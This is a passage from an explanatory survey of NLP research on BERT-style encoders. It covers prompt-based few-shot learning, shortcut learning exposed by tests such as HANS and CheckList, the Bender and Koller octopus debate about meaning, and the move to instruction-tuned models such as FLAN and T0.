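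They then plotted accuracy against the number of examples and measured the horizontal distance between the two curves. Let $n_H(a)$ be the number of examples the ordinary version needs to reach accuracy $a$, and $n_P(a)$ the number with a prompt. Over the range of accuracies from $a_1$ to $a_2$ that both versions reach, the prompt's average advantage is

$$\frac{1}{a_2-a_1}\int_{a_1}^{a_2}\left(n_H(a)-n_P(a)\right)da$$

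Suppose the prompted version reaches 70% with 100 examples and 80% with 500, while the ordinary version needs 400 examples to reach 70% and 1,000 to reach 80%. The prompt saves 300 examples at 70% and 500 at 80%. If both curves are straight lines between those two scores, the prompt saves an average of 400 examples over that range.

The table's second column gives this advantage and its standard deviation between runs. The third column shows how many examples meaningful answer words, such as "yes" and "no", were worth, which Le Scao and Rush measured by replacing them with random first names.

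| Task | Prompt compared with an output layer | Meaningful words compared with random names |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3,506 ± 536 | 150 ± 252 |
| BoolQ | 752 ± 46 | 299 ± 81 |
| MultiRC | 384 ± 378 | 74 ± 56 |
| COPA | 288 ± 242 | not tested |
| RTE | 282 ± 34 | 404 ± 68 |
| WSC | 281 ± 137 | not tested |
| CB | 90 ± 2 | 78 ± 2 |
| WiC | −424 ± 74 | −354 ± 166 |

A prompt was usually worth a few hundred training examples, though the estimates for COPA and MultiRC are very uncertain, and on WiC the prompt hurt performance. On MNLI it was worth 3,500 examples, which is less than 1% of the training set, so a prompt helps a lot when a developer has 200 examples but little when they have all 393,000.

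The results with random names as answer words suggest that the prompt doesn't always work as a description of the task. On CB, which has only about 250 training examples, nearly all of the prompt's benefit came from the meaning of the answer words. On MNLI, the sentence around the gap still helped, but almost none of the benefit came from the meaning of the answer words, apparently because with thousands of examples the model could learn that "Mary", say, stands for entailment.

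### Hidden validation data

Le Scao and Rush set aside between 50 and 500 labelled examples per SuperGLUE task for development, and did not count them as training examples. Both versions used the same development examples, so the comparison between them is fair. But a developer with only 32 labelled examples has none to set aside. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, argued that much few-shot research had this problem. Researchers reported using only a few training examples, but used a large labelled validation set to choose the prompt, the learning rate or when to stop training. Perez and colleagues call this "tuned" few-shot learning, and point out that anyone with so many extra labels could simply train on them.

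They tested what happens without the extra labels. On LAMA, they gave nine GPT models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, five solved examples in the input, and chose among about 12 prompts per relation using only those five. One method was cross-validation, which puts four examples in the input, checks the model's probability for the right answer to the fifth, and repeats this with each example left out in turn. The other was the codelength that Yogatama and colleagues had used to measure how fast BERT learns. Both methods were only slightly better than picking a prompt at random. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones, and using up to 40 examples to choose them didn't clearly help.

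For encoders, Perez and colleagues examined ADAPET, a successor to PET that also fine-tunes ALBERT-xxlarge and had the best few-shot score on SuperGLUE at the time. They tested 16 combinations of two settings, when to stop training and how many words to mask. For each task, they trained on four different sets of 32 examples.

| How the two settings were chosen | SuperGLUE average, development data |
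|---|---|
| Best, according to the validation set | 77.2 |
| Average of all 16 combinations | 73.9 |
| Chosen by codelength from the 32 examples | 73.4 |
| Chosen by cross-validation from the 32 examples | 73.0 |
| Worst | 69.4 |

Without validation data, ADAPET lost about four points and fell below the published scores of PET (74.1) and iPET (76.8). Its apparent progress over them had come from the extra labels. Part of the four points was luck, because they came from picking the best of 16 results on a validation set. ADAPET's lower score was still about the same as GPT-3's 73.2 on the same data, so a small encoder could still roughly match GPT-3. GPT-3's score also depended on prompts that its developers had compared on validation data.

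#### Tests where nobody could tune

PET may suffer less from this problem because it combines patterns instead of picking one. In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze reused their earlier settings without tuning them on SuperGLUE, though they picked ALBERT because it was the best masked model on the full SuperGLUE training sets. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts* (2021), they answered Perez and colleagues with new experiments on AG News, Yelp and Yahoo. They wrote 23 patterns for each task and trained on 10 or 100 examples without a development set. PET beat even the best single pattern every time. Its accuracy hardly changed when more than half of the patterns were random nonsense, and four good patterns worked almost as well as all 23.

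Schick and Schütze then entered PET in *RAFT* (2021), a benchmark of 11 practical classification tasks. Each task has 50 labelled examples, no validation set and a test set with secret labels, so entrants cannot tune on hidden data. PET came close to the performance of people without special expertise on seven of the tasks. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reports average scores of 62.7% for GPT-3, about 70% for PET, 73.5% for people and 75.8% for T-Few, a newer fine-tuning method. PET's lead over GPT-3 was larger on RAFT than on SuperGLUE, although Schick and Schütze had first worked out good settings on their three other datasets.

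*FewNLU* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) re-tested several methods under one procedure and concluded that earlier papers had misjudged both the scores and the gaps between methods. No single method was best on most tasks, but the best combination of methods came close to a model trained on the full data. *CLUES* (Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared models with people and found a "huge gap" on most tasks when there were few examples.

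## Whether high scores showed understanding

By 2021, encoders had passed the human scores on GLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and SuperGLUE, and people drew weaker or stronger conclusions from such results. The weakest is that a model does well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same collection as its training data that it did not train on. A stronger conclusion is that it would also do well on examples of the same task built in a different way, and the strongest is that it understands what it reads.

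A high score on held-out data doesn't show that a model will do well on data built differently, because the habits of a dataset's writers affect both the training and held-out examples. If crowdworkers asked to contradict a sentence usually just add "not", a model that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds "not" will score well on both. Such a pattern is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the right answer in the dataset but not in the task at large. In 2019 and 2020, several teams built tests on which particular shortcuts fail, and BERT did very badly on some of them.

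### Choosing the missing step in an argument

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model receives a claim and a reason, and chooses which of two statements connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

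In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned BERT-large on the task's 1,210 training examples with 20 random seeds. The best run scored 77% on the test items and the median run 71%. People scored 80% without training and 91% with it. Niven and Kao thought BERT's result was implausibly good, because the Google item requires some idea of what a search engine is and how consumer choice relates to monopoly, and the task doesn't supply that knowledge.

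They therefore looked for shortcuts. In 64% of the items, only one of the two statements contains "not", and that statement is the right one 61% of the time. They also trained BERT on the two statements without the claim or the reason, which left no argument to complete, and its best run still got 71% right.

Niven and Kao attribute the remaining six points to cues in the reasons and claims. This is less certain, because they added up differences between the best runs of several experiments. The word "not" can't explain much by itself. It points to the right statement only 52% of the time on the test items, so a model that followed it and otherwise guessed would score about 52%. BERT must have used many other cues.

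Niven and Kao then built a test in which cues in the statements don't help a model. They kept every item and added a copy with the claim negated, which swaps the right and wrong statements. In the copy of the Google item, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, and the right statement is that all other search engines redirect to it. A model that ignores the claim chooses the same statement both times and scores exactly 50%. BERT averaged 50% and scored 53% in its best run.

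Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned "nothing about argument comprehension". That is fair for the models they trained, but their results are weaker evidence about what an encoder could learn from better data, because a shortcut that fits the training examples lowers the loss just as well as reasoning would.

### Word overlap in entailment

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected a similar problem in models trained on MNLI, which has over 300 times as many examples. They named three shortcuts that a model might use to judge whether a premise entails a hypothesis.

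| Shortcut | The model answers "entailment" if | A pair on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | all the hypothesis's words are in the premise | "The doctors visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
| Subsequence | the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The senator near the lawyer danced." / "The lawyer danced." |
| Constituent | the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." / "The actor slept." |

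The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge," but the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. Both premises consist of the same seven words, which include every word of the hypothesis. A reader can tell who paid from the noun after "by." A model that relies on the overlap shortcut checks only for shared words, so it labels both pairs "entailment" and gets the second one wrong.

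MNLI contains little evidence against this shortcut. Among training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 are labeled entailment and 261 are not, so the shortcut is right 89% of the time. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation only in the premise, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care", so a model could handle them with a second shortcut about negation.

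The HANS test set (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) has 30,000 pairs from 30 templates. Half the pairs are entailed and half are not, but every pair fits one of the shortcuts. BERT-base scored about 84% on MNLI's test data. On HANS it got nearly all the entailed pairs right, but for most kinds of non-entailed pair it got almost every one wrong. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and the object, as in the example of the doctors and the lawyer.

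HANS was also harder than MNLI for people. Crowdworkers got 76% right and three linguists 97%. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so they were probably not using the same shortcuts as BERT.

#### One hundred copies of BERT

The score of 0% came from a single fine-tuned model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent. Every row after the first covers only non-entailed pairs in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise.

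| Test | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, development data | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 |
| HANS, all non-entailed overlap pairs | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| Premise with a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| Premise with a relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| Premise with two nouns joined by "and" | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Passive premise | 0 | 4 | 1 |

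A typical copy got 19% of the swapped-subject cases right, so the failure on them was partly bad luck. No copy got more than 4% right on non-entailed passives, so luck does not explain that failure. Every copy scored at least 99% on entailed passives, which is what the overlap shortcut would produce.

On MNLI, pairs of copies gave the same label to 93% of the examples on average, and all 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples. A developer could not have told from the MNLI scores alone which copies paid attention to word order. McCoy and colleagues think that many sets of weights fit MNLI equally well, so small random differences decide which one training reaches. They suggest using models with a stronger built-in preference for certain kinds of rule, or training data that covers more kinds of sentence.

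### What BERT represented about grammar

A model might fail on HANS because its vectors lack the grammatical information needed, or because fine-tuning didn't train it to use that information. To study the vectors, researchers use probes. They usually freeze the encoder and train a small classifier to predict some property from its vectors, such as whether a noun is the subject of a verb. If the classifier is accurate on new sentences, the vectors contain information about the property.

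By this standard BERT represented a good deal of grammar. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) deny that such models learn meaning but accept that they learn aspects of grammatical structure. They cite probing studies that found information in the models about phrase types, grammatical relations and who did what in a sentence. One study, by Hewitt and Manning, recovered an approximate diagram of which words depend on which. Goldberg separately found that the same version of BERT that failed on HANS did well on subject-verb agreement. To choose "are" over "is" in "The keys to the cabinet are old", a model has to connect the verb with "keys" rather than with the nearer noun, "cabinet".

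However, a probe doesn't show that a fine-tuned model uses the information, and the results can depend on the probing method. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. They reasoned that if BERT already represented subjects and objects, a few training examples should teach it that they matter for entailment, and it should then apply this to other kinds of sentence. If BERT lacked the information, it would need many examples of each kind.

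"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" (2020) describes swapping the subject and object in MNLI sentences, turning "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The experiments added up to 1,215 such pairs to MNLI's training set, nearly all labelled as non-entailed. With 405 of them, about 0.1% of the training set, BERT's accuracy on HANS's own subject-object swaps rose to 100%. The full 1,215 raised its accuracy on all non-entailed overlap pairs from 28% to 73% and left its MNLI score at 84%. Its accuracy on sentences with relative clauses also rose, from 33% to 83%, although none of the added pairs was designed to teach them.

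This is good evidence that BERT had much of the grammatical information but had not learned to apply it to entailment. However, BERT still scored only 13% on non-entailed passives, and Min and colleagues think its pretraining may not have given it a strong enough representation of the passive. The added pairs also lowered its accuracy somewhat on entailed pairs, where the shortcut had been giving the right answer.

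### Stronger encoders and more varied data

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Tu, Lalwani and colleagues tested whether stronger encoders relied less on shortcuts. They fine-tuned each model for 20 passes through the training data instead of the usual three or four. They tested the models on HANS and PAWS, a set of question pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. One pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" For PAWS, they trained the models on QQP, the Quora question pairs from GLUE. The scores are accuracy in percent.

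| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base design, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS. RoBERTa-large scored 77.1%. If it got nearly all the entailed pairs right, as BERT did, it got about 54% of the non-entailed pairs right, compared with about 25% for BERT-base. More pretraining, larger size and longer fine-tuning all helped. BERT-base stopped improving on MNLI after about three passes through the training data, but its HANS score kept rising until around the tenth.

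On PAWS, by contrast, the pretrained models did no better than the one without pretraining. Tu and colleagues explain both results by the number of counterexamples in the training data. When they removed the non-entailed pairs with the most word overlap from MNLI, most of the pretrained models fell to near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. The stronger encoders had learned more from a few exceptions to the word-overlap shortcut.

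QQP contains 247 exceptions, pairs of questions that use the same words but have different meanings. These were apparently too few for the models to learn PAWS, because its sentences are longer and more complicated than those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained the models directly on 11,990 PAWS pairs, accuracy rose slowly to around 90%. Encoders could therefore learn most of this task, but not from the data developers normally used.

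### Simple tests of ordinary abilities

HANS and PAWS each target one kind of shortcut. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for testing many abilities at once, modelled on the way engineers test software. The tester lists the abilities a task needs, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and writes up to three kinds of test for each:

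- simple sentences with known answers, such as "The food is not poor", which should not count as negative;
- changes that should leave the answer alone, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline;
- changes that should move the answer in a known direction, such as adding "You are lame" to a message, which should not make its sentiment more positive.

Ribeiro and colleagues used templates to turn one idea into hundreds of test sentences. They tested the sentiment analysis services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sold in November 2019, along with BERT-base and RoBERTa-base fine-tuned on film reviews. The figures are failure rates in percent.

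| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |
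| Replacing one place name with another | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |

These problems had not shown up in ordinary test data. BERT was right 91.5% of the time on the film reviews in the validation set that contain a negation, probably because other words in a review often indicate its sentiment. RoBERTa did much better than BERT on some tests, as it had on HANS, but it failed just as often on the question answered with "No".

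BERT-large had an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD but failed some basic tests of question answering. Given a text in which Aaron was an editor and Mark was an actor, it answered "Who is not an actor?" incorrectly, and it got every other question of that type wrong too. It also failed every test that required matching "he" and "she" to a man's and a woman's name. When the woman in a text was a doctor and the man was not, BERT named the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. With the roles reversed, it wrongly named the woman only 3.2% of the time.

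A probe can reveal little about how a finished system behaves. A probe by Tenney and colleagues identified types of name from BERT's vectors with 96.7% accuracy. But when Ribeiro and colleagues changed the name in one of two matching questions, for example from Donald Trump to John Green, a BERT fine-tuned on the QQP dataset of question pairs still called the questions duplicates 35.1% of the time.

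The failure rates are not an estimate of how often these systems went wrong in normal use, because Ribeiro and colleagues report mainly the tests with high failure rates, and few customers write sentences like "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." Still, people can answer these questions easily, and the method revealed faults that mattered to developers. In a five-hour session, the team behind Microsoft's service found many bugs it had not known about, even though it already tested the service extensively.

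### Tests made from a model's mistakes

McCoy and colleagues chose the sentences in HANS by a rule, before they knew how BERT would do. Other tests consist of examples that a particular model got wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes an entailment dataset of this kind, written by people in three rounds as they interacted with a model. After each round, the researchers set aside a new test set and trained a new model for the next round, so the examples became harder. Dua and colleagues had filtered questions for DROP in a similar way, using an older reading model.

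A dataset built from examples that a model gets wrong is useful for finding weaknesses and as training data, but Bowman argues that a model's absolute score on it is almost no evidence of its ability. If a model makes any mistakes, somebody can collect enough of them to build a test on which it scores zero. Similar models will also do badly on that test, however capable they are. Careful human annotators often disagree about entailment for legitimate reasons, so a test made only of examples where one annotator disagreed with the majority would give that annotator 0%.

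This objection applies to statements that BERT "can't handle negation" when the only evidence is a low score on examples chosen because BERT got them wrong. It doesn't apply to HANS or to Niven and Kao's balanced test, because neither team chose examples that way.

Low scores also go out of date quickly, as Bowman shows with Jia and Liang's 2017 test, which added distracting sentences to SQuAD paragraphs. On one version, the F1 of the best system Jia and Liang studied fell from 81 to 39. BERT-base later fell from 87 to 64 and XLNet-base from 89 to 69, drops about half as large.

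### Whether text alone can teach meaning

Better scores on harder tests don't necessarily persuade people that a model understands. *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020) recounts that at a 2015 symposium, somebody asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the proposers of the Winograd Schema Challenge, what to conclude if a statistical system passed it. Morgenstern replied that the challenge would then not be "the test we thought it was". Michael thinks the reply was right, since encoders later scored above 90% on pronouns like those in the challenge while still failing other simple tests. But Michael warns that if someone always answers this way, no evidence can change their opinion.

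Bender and Koller avoid the problem by arguing from how language models learn instead of from their scores. Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between language and something outside it. Bender and Koller define it as a set of pairs $(e,i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is a communicative intent that a speaker can use it to convey. To understand $e$ is to recover $i$. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window.
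2. A language model trains only on form, the visible or audible side of language. For BERT, this means strings of tokens with some of them masked.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to learn which expressions go with which intents.

It follows that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, however much text it gets. The first premise is a definition, and the second is true of BERT's pretraining, so most of the dispute is about the third.

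Bender and Koller support their claim with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and in time learns to predict B's replies. One day the octopus cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

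The octopus can probably manage small talk, which needs to be coherent but seldom depends on facts about the islands. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that after similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because A reads an intention into the words. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus fails here because a useful answer requires connecting the words to real sticks and a real bear.

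Bender and Koller make the same point with computer code. They argue that a language model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, but not on the results of running them, has no way to learn what output a program will produce.

#### Replies to the octopus argument

Michael points out that the octopus story illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it. The octopus only has to send the right text, which it has been learning to predict, so it isn't obvious why a clever enough octopus must fail. Bender and Koller claim only that some sufficiently sensitive test would expose it, so no single success can refute them.

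Michael also doubts that individual failures show much. When Ettinger gave BERT the sentence "A robin is not a [MASK]", its top prediction was "robin". But BERT's pretraining rewards likely words rather than true statements, so a poor completion may show only that the prompt was unsuitable. The same objection applies to Kassner and Schütze's sentence about birds that cannot fly.

Michael mainly replies that text may teach nearly everything except a small connection to the world, which participants in the debate called a toehold. Suppose the octopus has learned from text where every colour word lies on scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and vivid to washed out, but has never seen what these words refer to. It comes ashore, and A shows it examples of both ends of each scale. It can then pick out lavender without having been shown that colour. It seems wrong to say that it learned the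 meaning of "lavender" entirely on land.

Code may even contain some evidence of its own meaning. Many Java programs include tests, lines that state what a function should return for a given input. To predict the next token in such a line, a model has to work out the function's result, which amounts to running the function. Bender and Koller grant that tests provide some information about meaning, but only to a learner whose developer has equipped it to recognise them. Michael replies that a learner may be able to notice tests using only the general tendency of any learning system to look for useful patterns.

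Michael thinks only part of the argument survives, as a warning about how a model reaches its answers. A system that has learned which words go together may go wrong when circumstances change, because it may have missed the causes behind the pattern. It also doesn't treat truth as a separate category. A model trained on text learns common beliefs, news reports and encyclopedia entries, which often but not always agree with the facts, so users still have to decide which of its outputs count as facts.

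Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only on form. They exclude models fine-tuned on tasks such as reading comprehension, because the labels carry information about how texts relate to each other, and a model might learn some aspects of meaning from that. The argument therefore does not apply to most of BERT's best-known results. For fine-tuned models, their doubts rest on experiments such as HANS and the argument task, which concern particular datasets.

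Bowman accepts the argument under Bender and Koller's definition of meaning but denies that it is enough on its own to predict anything about tasks done wholly in language. A translation system could learn a detailed internal model of the world from text alone and use it to interpret every sentence, and it would still be working without meaning in their sense, however good its translations were. Similarly, Bender and Koller would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding if a system trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as accurately as one trained on matched translations.

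## Why encoders did not write text or follow instructions

BERT could not respond to a request such as "Summarise this email in one sentence", for two reasons. It had no straightforward way to write a sentence, and it had never been trained to carry out requests. Decoders had only the second problem. GPT-3 could write from the start, but OpenAI had to train it further before it followed instructions reliably.

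### Hidden words and next words

A decoder gives a text a probability by splitting it into steps. For a text $x$ of $L$ tokens,

$$p(x)=p(x^1)\prod_{i=2}^{L}p(x^i\mid x^1,\dots,x^{i-1})$$

Every factor in this product is a next-token prediction, which a decoder learns to make in pretraining and repeats to write a text.

BERT instead estimates $p(x_t\mid X_{\backslash t})$, the probability of one token given the whole text with only that token hidden. Adding up the logarithms gives a score called the pseudo-log-likelihood:

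$$\text{PLL}(X)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid X_{\backslash t})$$

This score isn't the logarithm of a probability. A language with only two equally common texts, "San Francisco" and "Los Angeles", shows why. A decoder gives "San" a probability of ½ and "Francisco" after "San" a probability of 1, so the whole text correctly gets ½. A masked model predicts each word with the other as input, so both predictions have a probability of 1. Their product is 1 for each text, and the two products add up to 2, whereas the probabilities of all texts must add up to 1.

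The score can still help to rank sentences, as *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) showed, but it is too high for long words that the tokenizer splits into pieces. In an extreme example from *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, DeBERTa scores "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious" at −2.1 and the far more common "super" at −9.6, because each of the long word's nine pieces is easy to guess from the other eight.

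Writing from scratch is even harder. Suppose a language has only two equally common texts, "San Francisco" and "Los Angeles". If both words are masked, the model gives "San" and "Los" a 50% probability each for the first word, and "Francisco" and "Angeles" the same for the second. Software that fills the two gaps independently will write "San Angeles" or "Los Francisco" half the time. BERT was also rarely trained on mostly masked texts, because pretraining left about 85% of the tokens unchanged.

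An encoder returns one vector for each input token, so someone has to choose the number of masks, and therefore the length of the answer, in advance. Generating text with an encoder is also slow, because each new word changes the vectors of all the others and the network has to process the whole text again. A decoder can avoid this by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens, which later tokens never change.

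### Sampling text from BERT

Wang and Cho (2019), in *BERT has a Mouth, and It Must Speak*, generated text with BERT without further training. They started with a row of 40 masks. At each step, their program masked a random position and filled it with a word drawn from BERT's 100 most probable candidates. It repeated this many times so that it could revise each word to fit the words around it.

Their justification was that BERT is a Markov random field, a model that gives each text a score and divides by the sum of the scores of all possible texts:

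$$p_\theta(X)=\frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\prod_{t=1}^{T}\phi_t(X)$$

Here $\phi_t(X)$ is the exponential of BERT's raw score for token $t$, and $Z(\theta)$ is the sum over all possible sequences. With 30,000 vocabulary entries and 40 positions, $Z$ has about $10^{179}$ terms, but replacing one word at a time avoids computing it. The argument is mistaken because changing one word also changes the scores of all the other words, and the replacement step uses only the score of the word it changes. Cho later wrote in the title of a blog post that BERT "is not an MRF". *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) lists the post in its references. The procedure still produces text, but there is no guarantee about which distribution the text comes from.

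Wang and Cho generated 1,000 passages with each model and asked people to rate the fluency of 100 of them on a four-point scale. They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to another language model, and self-BLEU, which is higher when a model's passages resemble each other.

| Source of the text | Fluency | Perplexity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2.37 | 331 | 9.4 |
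| BERT-base | 2.65 | 279 | 10.1 |
| GPT | 2.80 | 154 | 40.0 |
| Real Wikipedia text | not rated | 54 | 9.8 |
| Real text from books | not rated | 314 | 12.5 |

Perplexity is a poor guide here, since real text from books scored worse than BERT-base's passages. The standard error of each average fluency score is below 0.1, so BERT-large was clearly less fluent than GPT, while BERT-base's small deficit could be chance. Wang and Cho note that all the averages are within a standard deviation of each other, but the standard deviation measures how much individual passages vary. BERT's passages were about as varied as real text, and GPT's were much more repetitive.

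BERT's fluent text did not always make sense. One passage from BERT-base begins "the nearest regional centre is alemanno, with another connection to potenza and maradona". The experiment also used no prompts, so it did not test whether BERT could write what a user asked for.

### One text-to-text format for every task

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced T5, which combines an encoder that reads the input with a decoder that writes the answer. T5 handles every task by reading text and writing text. For entailment, the input is the name of the task followed by the two sentences, and the model writes a word such as "contradiction". For translation it writes the translated sentence, and for similarity it writes a number. T5 could use the same weights for all of these tasks, whereas BERT needed a new output layer for each.

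T5's pretraining was still a form of masked prediction. It hid 15% of the tokens in runs of about three, replaced each run with a numbered marker, and trained the decoder to write the missing runs. In "The ferry leaves the harbour every morning at seven", the hidden runs might be "leaves the harbour" and "seven". The encoder then reads "The ferry", marker 1, "every morning at", and marker 2, and the decoder writes marker 1, "leaves the harbour", marker 2, and "seven". A marker can stand for any number of words, so the length of the answer is not fixed in advance.

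T5 could write text, but it could not follow instructions in general. The task names in its input worked because it had trained on those tasks, and a user could not reliably get it to do a new task just by describing it.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks at once, with each task described in ordinary words. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, applied it to a decoder with 137 billion parameters and called the result FLAN. The recipe has four steps:

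1. Collect labelled datasets, in their case more than 60.
2. Write templates that turn the examples into instructions. An entailment pair might become the two sentences followed by "Can we conclude the second from the first? Yes, no or maybe?"
3. Fine-tune the model on a mixture of all the datasets.
4. Test it on types of task that were not in the mixture.

To test FLAN on entailment, Wei and colleagues had to leave all entailment datasets out of its tuning, because a model trained on one has a head start on the others. FLAN did substantially better than the same model without the tuning, and it beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 was given no examples. They found that the number of datasets, the size of the model and the use of natural-language instructions were all key to this success.

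*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh et al., 2022), which first appeared in October 2021, used the same approach on a version of T5. The resulting model, T0, often beat models 16 times its size. The experiments also showed that having many differently worded prompts was important.

*What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) reports that T0 averaged 62.5% on 11 datasets it had not trained on. The version of T5 it started from averaged 43.2%, barely above the 41.7% for guessing. The tuning that produced T0 used 13 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 1.4 trillion in pretraining. With so little tuning, the model probably learned little new about language and mostly learned how to use what it already knew.

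FLAN and T0 learned mainly from research datasets, where answers are often a word or a short phrase. InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), learned from requests that users had typed into OpenAI's service. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on good responses that people had written to some of these requests. People then compared several of the model's responses to the same request, and OpenAI used their preferences as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated responses more probable. InstructGPT has the same architecture as GPT-3 but is better at obeying explicit constraints in a request, so being a decoder was not enough for GPT-3 to follow instructions well.

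### Separating architecture from training

All the instruction-following models described so far have a decoder. BERT's kind of masking made writing text awkward, and researchers used most of their instruction data to train models with a decoder, which were also the largest models they built. Later experiments suggest that reading in both directions was not what held encoders back.

Wang and colleagues compared three model designs that include a decoder. An ordinary decoder reads everything from left to right. A prefix decoder reads the prompt in both directions and then writes from left to right. An encoder-decoder, like T5, uses one network to read the prompt and another to write. They trained the designs on 168 billion tokens of the same web text, using either next-token prediction or T5's form of masked prediction, and then gave each model the instruction tuning used for T0.

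The table shows average accuracy on the 11 datasets used for T0 and on a broader set of about 30. In the prefix decoder and the encoder-decoder, next-token prediction covers only the text after a randomly chosen point.

| Design and pretraining | T0 tests, before tuning | T0 tests, after | Broader tests, before | Broader tests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder, next token | 42.4 | 51.4 | 44.2 | 50.4 |
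| Prefix decoder, next token | 41.8 | 54.0 | 43.5 | 48.9 |
| Encoder-decoder, next token | 41.7 | 45.8 | 39.9 | 44.2 |
| Decoder, masked | not tested | 50.3 | not tested | 47.1 |
| Prefix decoder, masked | not tested | 55.2 | not tested | 51.0 |
| Encoder-decoder, masked | not tested | 60.6 | not tested | 51.3 |
| Guessing | 41.7 | 41.7 | 32.9 | 32.9 |

Before the models were tuned to follow prompts, the ordinary decoder performed best. Masked models did much worse, and scored only 34.6 to 37.8 on the broader tests halfway through pretraining. After tuning, the best model was an encoder-decoder with masked pretraining. Masked prediction therefore prepared models well for learning to follow prompts, although they followed them poorly without tuning.

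The encoder-decoders had 11 billion parameters and the other designs 4.8 billion. Wang and colleagues chose these sizes to equalise computation, but the extra parameters may explain part of the encoder-decoder's lead. The two masked decoders can be compared more fairly because they have the same size, data and objective. The one that read the prompt in both directions scored 4.9 points higher on the T0 tests and 3.9 points higher on the broader ones. So two-way reading, an encoder's defining feature, helped these models follow instructions.

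Wang and colleagues also converted models from one type to the other. A prefix decoder with masked pretraining needed 105 billion more tokens to predict next words as well as a decoder trained from scratch on 168 billion. Converting in the other direction took 30% of the tokens needed to train from scratch. Much of what a network learns from one objective is therefore useful for the other.

Wang and colleagues left out encoders without a decoder because such models can produce only as many tokens as they receive. The study's tests mostly involve choosing between given answers, so they are a weak measure of how well the models write.

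### Learning from examples in the input

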